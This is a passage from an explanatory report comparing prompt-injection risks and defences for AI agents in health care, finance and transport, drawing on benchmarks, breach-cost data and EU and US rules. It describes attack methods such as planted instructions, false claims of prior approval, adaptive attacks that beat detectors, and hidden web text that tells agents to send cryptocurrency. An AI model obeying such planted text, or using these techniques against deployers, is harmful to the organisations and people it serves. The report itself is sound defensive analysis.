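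How often agents make ordinary mistakes also varies by domain, but the pattern differs between models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 17 models on business tasks with no attacker, repeating each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 failed 50.0% of the time on travel tasks and 29.4% on customer support for an online bank. Kimi K3 failed more often on banking (58.7%) than on travel (38.2%). GPT-6 Astra failed most often on car insurance tasks, at 53.5%.

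Retail tasks were the easiest for 16 of the 17 models, so not every difference depends on the model. But the researchers may have written easier tasks for retail. An airline that sees a high failure rate for travel should check which model and tasks produced it before attributing it to the industry.

### Tests that span several industries

Newer tests cover more complicated work than answering a customer. One is *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026 by PromptArmor, which sells AI security and helps companies assess the risks of their AI suppliers. It starts with GDPval, a collection of realistic office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and adds attacks based on ones that PromptArmor's researchers found in the real world. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or alter a system.

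| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| Beam | 72.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

The first 21 models tested averaged 34.9%. Beam did far worse here than in its developer's test, which used a fixed planted message.

These rates combine every industry in the test. A bank can use them to help choose between models, but not to find out whether banks are at greater risk than hospitals. A breakdown by industry would need to be read with care, because it would probably rest on few attempts. Every rate on the leaderboard is a multiple of 1/210, which suggests that PromptArmor made 210 attempts on each model. If those were split evenly among seven industries, for example, each industry would have 30, enough to detect only large differences.

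Alice, which also sells AI security products, tested agents in seven industries, including health care and finance but not transport. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) describes 147 scenarios in which an agent doing office work meets a planted instruction or some other trap. Eight models attempted each scenario three times, and a jury of eight models scored their behaviour. A model failed a scenario if any of its three attempts scored too low on security.

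On average, the models failed 75% of the scenarios. The chance of failure in a single attempt was probably lower. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, a failure rate of about 37% per attempt would produce that result. Since some scenarios are harder than others, the average for a single attempt would be between 37% and 75%.

Alice later retested newer versions of several models. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but the announcement gives two failure rates for it, 0.17 in the text and 0.24 in a table. The table also lists 35 failures, and 35 out of 147 is 0.24, so the higher figure is probably right. Alice works with model developers to fix the weaknesses it finds, so it stands to benefit from both the bad first results and the later improvement.

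Cohen and Segal's announcement compares models rather than industries. If Alice divided its scenarios evenly, each industry would have 21. A model that failed 16 in health care and 13 in finance would have failure rates of 76% and 62%, but a difference of three scenarios could easily be due to chance.

Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* examines whether an attack that works in one domain also works in others. Lambda, which rents out computing power for AI, ran a competition with the University of California, Berkeley, in which 22 teams each built one agent to attack and another to defend. The final round had 21 scenarios the teams hadn't seen before and produced 1,433 winning attacks.

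Lambda sorted these attacks into ten groups by their method of persuasion. Four groups, containing 664 of the attacks (46%), each worked in several scenarios, and together they worked in 14 of the 21. For example, a false claim that somebody had already approved a request worked on an agent that checked expenses and on one that reordered industrial supplies. Each of the other six groups succeeded mostly in one scenario.

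The teams' results support this. One team built an attacker that recognised the type of scenario and chose a method made for it. The team did well in the public round but fell at least 13 places when the scenarios changed, while another team that relied on general methods rose at least 13 places. Similarly, in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, nearly identical texts worked in many different scenarios.

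All the agents in Lambda's competition ran on one small open model, so some of the shared weaknesses may be specific to that model, although the same groups of attacks ranked highest in early tests on larger commercial models. The 46% is a share of the winning attacks, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. Still, a hospital that tests its agent only with medical attacks would miss methods that already work on agents that process expenses, and a bank's tests wouldn't cover anything specific to medical records.

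### How likely an attack is and how much it costs

A success rate leaves out what each success costs. Here is an invented example. Suppose that every successful attack on an airline's agent costs the airline a $300 refund, and every successful attack on a health portal discloses a record, at a cost of $10,000. With success rates close to Zhang's, the expected loss from one attempt is:

- airline: 0.56 × $300 = $168
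- health portal: 0.04 × $10,000 = $400

The health portal loses more than twice as much per attempt as the airline, on average, even though 96% of attempts on the portal fail. Attacks on the airline succeed 14 times as often, so the portal's expected loss is higher whenever a disclosure costs more than 14 refunds, or $4,200.

The number of attempts can reverse the order again. Almost any passenger would like a refund, but fewer people could use a stranger's medical record. If 1,000 people tried to get the refund and 100 tried to get a record, the airline would expect to lose $168,000 and the health portal $40,000. We can't learn the number of attempts to expect from Zhang's test or the newer ones, because the researchers decided how many attacks to make.

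There is some evidence that attackers choose targets for financial gain. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). This is more worrying than another laboratory result because it is a real attempt at theft by indirect injection, though it doesn't prove that any agent paid.

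An average can also obscure the most serious losses. An agent that loses $400 on every attempt has the same expected loss as one that loses $4 million once in 10,000 attempts. A clinic could budget for the first, but the second might force it to close. A refund can't be much more than the fare, while an agent that can open every patient's record could leak them all in one attack. Dollar figures are also inadequate when an attack could kill someone.

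### What data breaches cost in each industry

The best-known figures for real losses come from IBM, which sells security software and services. For IBM's 2026 report, the research firm Ponemon Institute interviewed leaders at 602 organisations in 17 industries. All the organisations had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*).

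| Industry | Average cost per breach |
|---|---|
| Health care | $6.64 million |
| Finance | $6.29 million |
| Technology | $5.50 million |
| Industrial | $5.50 million |
| All industries | $4.99 million |

Transport isn't among the five industries with the most expensive data breaches. Entertainment, in fifth place, averaged $5.4 million per breach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*.

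These figures cover breaches of every kind, most of which may not have involved generative AI. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* attributes 55% of breaches to malicious attacks, 23% to human error and 22% to IT failures. In health care, malicious attacks caused 59%, according to IBM's *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026), so about four in ten health care breaches had no attacker.

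IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million. In these breaches the attackers used AI, but the victims may not have had an AI system to attack. More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. All of them had suffered some kind of breach, so this figure isn't the rate for organisations in general.

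The $350,000 gap between health care and finance may also be unreliable. HIPAA Guide's *U.S. Data Breach Costs Reach All Time High* reports that only 2% of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition, or about 12, came from health care. If the 2026 sample was similar, a single health care breach that cost an extra $4.2 million could account for the whole gap. But health care has had the highest average cost for 13 years in a row, so its top ranking probably isn't due to chance.

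The $6.64 million figure is the average for a whole breach, which may involve many records, so a hospital can't use it in the calculation above as the cost of one leaked record. It also covers what the organisation pays but leaves out the harm to patients. The figures are even less useful for transport, because an attack can make a car hit a pedestrian without leaking any data.

### Health care, finance and transport compared

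Health care organisations took an average of 220 days to discover a breach and another 72 to contain it, compared with 183 and 64 days across all industries. A bank has seconds to stop an instant transfer, and a car that misreads a sign has seconds to correct the error. These differences in time, and in whether anyone can undo the harm, are better established than any ranking of the three sectors by attack success rate. They also vary within each sector, so the table gives more than one answer where the answer depends on how the system is used.

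| | Health care | Finance | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main entry points | Referral letters, scans and imported records | Payment descriptions, invoices, web pages and customers' own agents | Passengers' messages and partners' web pages; for vehicles, any writing the camera can see |
| What is at stake | Patients' health, private records and prescriptions | Money, account details and customers' trust | Refunds and passenger records; for vehicles, people's lives |
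| Can anyone undo the harm? | Staff can correct a false entry, but not a leaked diagnosis or a serious injury | Banks can often reverse card payments, but instant transfers and cryptocurrency are harder to recover, and leaked data stays leaked | An airline can correct a booking, but nobody can undo a fatal collision |
| Time to intervene | Often minutes to days before a clinician acts on a false entry; almost none once an agent sends data out | Hours if the bank holds a payment; seconds for an instant transfer | Often hours or days for a booking; a second or two for a moving vehicle |

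## Which safeguards carry over from one sector to another?

A safeguard carries over to a new sector if the conditions it relies on also hold there. Holding back a suspicious payment works for a bank if the payment can wait and someone can judge it in the meantime. A hospital can usually hold a routine prescription in the same way, but a car that has misread a sign can't wait for someone to check its reading.

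These conditions are easy to overlook because the sector that developed a safeguard already meets them. The table applies the test to nine safeguards and gives the basis for each answer.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Does it carry over? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Ordinary software can refuse the model's actions | Yes | Tests on banking, travel and office tasks; reasoning for hospitals and vehicles |
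| Treating retrieved text as untrusted | The deployer knows which text outsiders could have written | Yes | Experiments show the need in all three sectors |
| Logging | Someone stores the record and reads it | Yes | Reasoning |
| Filters | Hostile text or actions look different from normal ones | After retuning | Tests on several kinds of task |
| Confirmation thresholds | A person has the time and knowledge to judge | After retuning | Mostly reasoning, with one small test |
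| Test scenarios | The test resembles the real work | After retuning | Competitions and benchmarks |
| Payment reversal | Someone can give back what the victim lost | Only where the loss is money | Reasoning |
| Clinician review | An expert can check the answer against the patient or the original record | Only where such an expert is available | Reasoning |
| Safe stop | Stopping is safer than carrying on | Only to other machines that can stop safely | Reasoning |

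A "yes" means that the rule carries over but its settings do not. Banks and hospitals should both limit what an agent can do, but each needs its own list of permitted actions. The last three safeguards depend less on the sector than their names suggest. For example, an airline can refund a fare and a hospital can cancel a bill, so reversal works for some losses in all three sectors.

### The same defences on four kinds of work

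No published experiment seems to have tested the same set of defences in a bank, a hospital and a vehicle. The closest evidence comes from AgentDojo, whose simulated agents do banking, travel planning, workplace chat, and office work such as email and calendars. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, compared six defences on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attack cases.

One of the six was their own system, Kairos, which runs outside the agent and approves most of its actions by fixed rules. It holds back doubtful actions until a second model or a person decides whether to release them, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

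The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of work, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it, averaged over the four kinds of work.

| Defence | Banking | Workplace chat | Travel | Office work | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 88.6% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 82.7% |
| Marking untrusted text | 45.1% | 81.9% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 81.7% |
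| Repeating the user's request | 36.8% | 74.3% | 37.1% | 30.0% | 87.6% |
| Detector for planted instructions | 3.5% | 16.2% | 0% | 18.3% | 40.1% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls | 9.7% | 7.6% | 17.9% | 10.8% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 0% | 85.1% |

In all four kinds of work, the three systems that limit an agent's actions (Progent, CaMeL and Kairos) let fewer attacks through than marking text or repeating the request did. This is fairly good evidence that least privilege carries over, though the size of the benefit varies. In workplace chat, Progent prevented more than nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in travel it prevented only about one in six.

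In travel, the detector stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 67.9% with no defence. A travel company that looked only at attack success rates would miss this drop.

A safeguard's effect can depend as much on the model as on the kind of work. Repeating the user's request made travel attacks more successful against GPT-4.1, but reduced their success rate from 15.0% to 2.1% when Qwen3.6-35B was the agent. The share of ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL also varies between tests: it was 38% here and 77% in its developers' own tests.

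Even Kairos needed settings for each kind of work. For every tool, Hempel and colleagues had to state whether its actions were reversible and which field named the recipient. A hospital would have to do the same for its own tools, and it is harder to say whether a prescription is reversible than whether an email is. The researchers also tested refusing all doubtful actions instead of holding them for a decision. Attack success hardly changed, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%.

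Holding actions reduces task completion when later steps depend on them. In a separate set of open-ended tasks, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% with no defence to 37.1% with Kairos.

Hempel and colleagues tested their own system and ran each combination only once. They also left out harm caused by an agent's answer alone. This is a serious gap when applying the results to health care, where a false summary can injure a patient even if the agent takes no action.

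Newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks much better than older ones. *GRAD* (2026) reports that one of 70 workplace chat attacks succeeded against DeepSeek Flash with no defence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that none of 20 banking attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and none of 20 against Gemini 3 Flash. However, Fable 5 didn't complete any of its banking tasks while the planted text was present.

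The same test shows why a bank has to tune its thresholds. A strict list of approved payees cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% on both models, because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. No attack had succeeded without the list, so it only made the agents less useful. A hospital that allowed referrals only to specialists it had used before would have a similar problem.

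These tests used fixed attacks, though. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models and six kinds of work, with an attacker that revised its text after seeing what worked. One detector had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt.

Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to follow a document's instructions than when the user named the action. A bank's agent that follows any payment instructions in an invoice therefore shares a weakness with a hospital's agent that carries out any recommendations in a discharge letter. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) likewise links differences between AgentDojo's groups to how long the tasks are and how many tools they involve. Banks and hospitals both have long and short tasks, so the sector alone is a poor guide to which defence will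 work.

### Does the type of system matter more than the sector?

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that defences built for systems that take a question and return an answer don't "transfer cleanly" to agents.

1. An attacker normally has to type to a chatbot, but can reach an agent by writing something it will read.
2. An agent works through many steps, so one planted instruction can affect everything it does afterwards.
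3. The harm can outlast the conversation, because the agent may already have changed a file or sent a payment.

If they are right, a filter on the user's messages is in the wrong place to protect an agent, and a filter on its final answer may act too late.

This reasoning is stronger than the figures that Zhang and colleagues cite for it. They report that one type of filter catches about 90% of one kind of machine-written jailbreak, that an agent followed 24% of planted instructions in one test, and that malicious tool descriptions misled a model 72.8% of the time in another. These tests used different models and attacks, and none tried the same defence on both a chatbot and an agent. Zhang and colleagues also cite a test in which more capable models were easier to fool with planted text, whereas the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena found only a weak link between capability and resistance.

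Wang and colleagues provide better support. They tested eight defences on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file. Many of the defences had looked effective in earlier tests because they kept outside text from influencing the model, but the agent can't do these tasks without using that text. No defence was trustworthy, useful and fast at once, and some took up to three times as much computation as an undefended agent. The test compares two kinds of agent task, so it supports the argument about chatbots only indirectly.

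A defence sometimes works better on a system that plans actions than on one that interprets images. A second check by the same model did little for most of the models that read cancer images, but it worked well for the robot arm's planner, where the checker could compare the plan with the operator's command. An agent has more capabilities for an attacker to misuse, but it also produces specific actions that a defender can check.

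The argument therefore holds best for defences that look for hostile text. It doesn't apply to least privilege or logging. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend both for agents, along with human confirmation of actions that have lasting effects.

Other researchers already sort defences by type of system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 references, chosen by screening 2,217 from four databases and following up their citations. It matches threats and defences to use cases such as chatbots, retrieval systems, agents and models built into other applications, rather than to industries. It also considers design choices, including where the input comes from and what the system can access.

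Together with the AgentDojo results, that decision suggests that a hospital's records agent needs many of the same controls as a bank's payment agent, and fewer of those that suit the hospital's image-reading software. But the decision was about how to organise research, so it doesn't prove that the sector is unimportant. The sector still largely determines how long staff have to intervene, whether they can undo the harm and who may approve an action.

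### A bank assistant's controls in a hospital and a car

Suppose a supplier has built seven controls around a bank's bill-paying agent. It now offers the same controls to a hospital, for an agent that prepares prescriptions, and to a carmaker, for a model that plans the car's path. Nobody seems to have tested moving controls between sectors like this, so the answers below are based on reasoning.

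| Control | At the bank | In the hospital | In the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of permitted actions | The agent can pay bills but not change login details | Works with a new list | Works with a new list |
| Leaving out text from strangers | The agent never sees payment descriptions | Breaks, because a referral letter contains the information the agent needs | Breaks, because the car has to read road signs |
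| €100 limit per payment | Caps the loss | Breaks, because a safe quantity of one drug can be a fatal quantity of another | Breaks, because even a slow car can kill someone |
| Holding suspicious actions | A payment waits for a few hours | Works for routine prescriptions but not in an emergency | Breaks while the car is moving |
| Approval by the user | The customer knows whom she meant to pay | Works only if a clinician approves and has time to check the record | Breaks while the car is moving |
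| Refund | Restores the money | Breaks once the patient has taken the drug | Breaks after a collision |
| Log | Shows what the agent did | Works, but now contains health data | Works if it includes what the camera saw |

Several of the controls work at a bank but not in a hospital or a car, because they block any action that might be unsafe. Doing nothing is nearly always safe at a bank, since a late payment is usually only a nuisance. In a hospital, withholding an urgent drug may hurt the patient, and a car that stops whenever a sign looks odd may stop somewhere dangerous, such as a tunnel.

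A simple calculation shows how this changes a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *h* the cost of allowing a harmful action, and *c* the cost of delaying a good one. Holding the action costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, while releasing it costs *ph*, so the deployer should hold it when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

In an invented example, a delayed payment costs a bank €5 and a stolen one costs €995, so the bank should hold any payment with more than a 0.5% chance of being theft. If delaying an urgent drug does a fifth as much harm as giving the wrong one, a hospital should hold an urgent prescription only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 17%. With the bank's 0.5% threshold, the hospital would delay urgent prescriptions that were 99% certain to be correct.

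The hospital also needs a lower threshold for holding routine prescriptions, where a delay does little harm. The formula assumes that holding a harmful action for review always prevents the harm, but a tired reviewer may approve the action anyway. The formula doesn't help in a moving car, where nobody has time to review a held action.

### Can companies find the missing conditions?

In threat modelling, engineers draw a diagram of a system, list how someone could attack each part and choose defences. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three threat-modelling methods on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports.

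The results were compared with OWASP's earlier list of ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant to the system. Two of the three methods identified prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, poisoning and excessive use of computing power. The third identified all of these except prompt injection.

None of the methods identified supply-chain flaws or excessive agency, which means giving a system more power than it needs. A company could therefore follow any of them carefully without checking who could tamper with its software packages, the weakness behind the LiteLLM attack, or whether its agent had too much access, even though least privilege is one of the safeguards that carry over most easily.

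Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods after reading a report of the results, but hadn't used the methods themselves. They preferred the one that came with its own software, and asked for templates, short training sessions and a link to their work-tracking system. The study covered only one system, so a hospital or carmaker might find different gaps. Either could still add two questions to its own method: what is the worst the agent could do with its permissions, and who can change each part the agent depends on?

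### Rules that apply in every sector

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to risk and applies across industries. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in transport infrastructure, AI in robot-assisted surgery and credit scoring among its examples of high-risk uses. High-risk systems will have to resist attacks, record events automatically and allow people to oversee them. Deployers will normally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

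These duties fit the results of the transfer test fairly well. Every high-risk system needs a log, but the right form of oversight depends on how the system is used. Hempel and colleagues suggest that holding back irreversible actions could help with both record-keeping and oversight, although compliance would depend on the whole system.

The AI Act's timetable changed in July 2026, so older guidance may give the wrong dates. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the current dates.

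| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The rules for general-purpose models already include a security duty. Developers of the most powerful ones must protect them with adequate cybersecurity.

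The last two dates in the table come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July and delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a company following an official harmonised standard meets the legal duties that standard covers. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. Until they publish one on security, each company has to work out for itself how much protection is enough.

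In the United States, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is compulsory for federal agencies and voluntary for most other organisations. NIST is now developing overlays, which select and adapt those controls for AI. It has proposed separate overlays for language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents, a division by type of system much like the one Moia and colleagues use.

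In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI and plans for a series of reports. According to Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment*, the overlays should let organisations tailor the controls to their circumstances. A hospital and a bank could start from the same overlay for AI agents and set different limits.

Companies that operate in both the EU and the United States may find it easier to build to the stricter rules. *Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026) concludes that EU rules serve in practice as the highest common technical baseline for generative AI systems. A hospital supplier would still have to comply with US privacy law.

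### Where sector rules pull apart

The AI Act treats sectors differently. Its high-risk duties will apply directly to a bank's credit-scoring system and to many medical devices. For cars, aircraft, trains and ships, it mostly leaves the requirements to existing safety laws, which it amends so that regulators take these duties into account when they write new rules.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into this second category. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the machinery regulation. A company that puts the same model into a diagnostic device and a warehouse robot could therefore have to prove its security under two different laws.

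Rules on human control can require systems in different sectors to do opposite things when a person doesn't respond. EU payment law normally requires the customer to approve an online payment, so the payment doesn't go through if she doesn't respond. Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, the car must begin to stop if the driver doesn't respond. A supplier therefore couldn't sell a single confirmation step that satisfied both sets of rules.

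The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ, as a European bank must send its first notice within four hours and a hospital within 72. A supplier that serves both can still use one logging design, as long as staff can find what they need within four hours.
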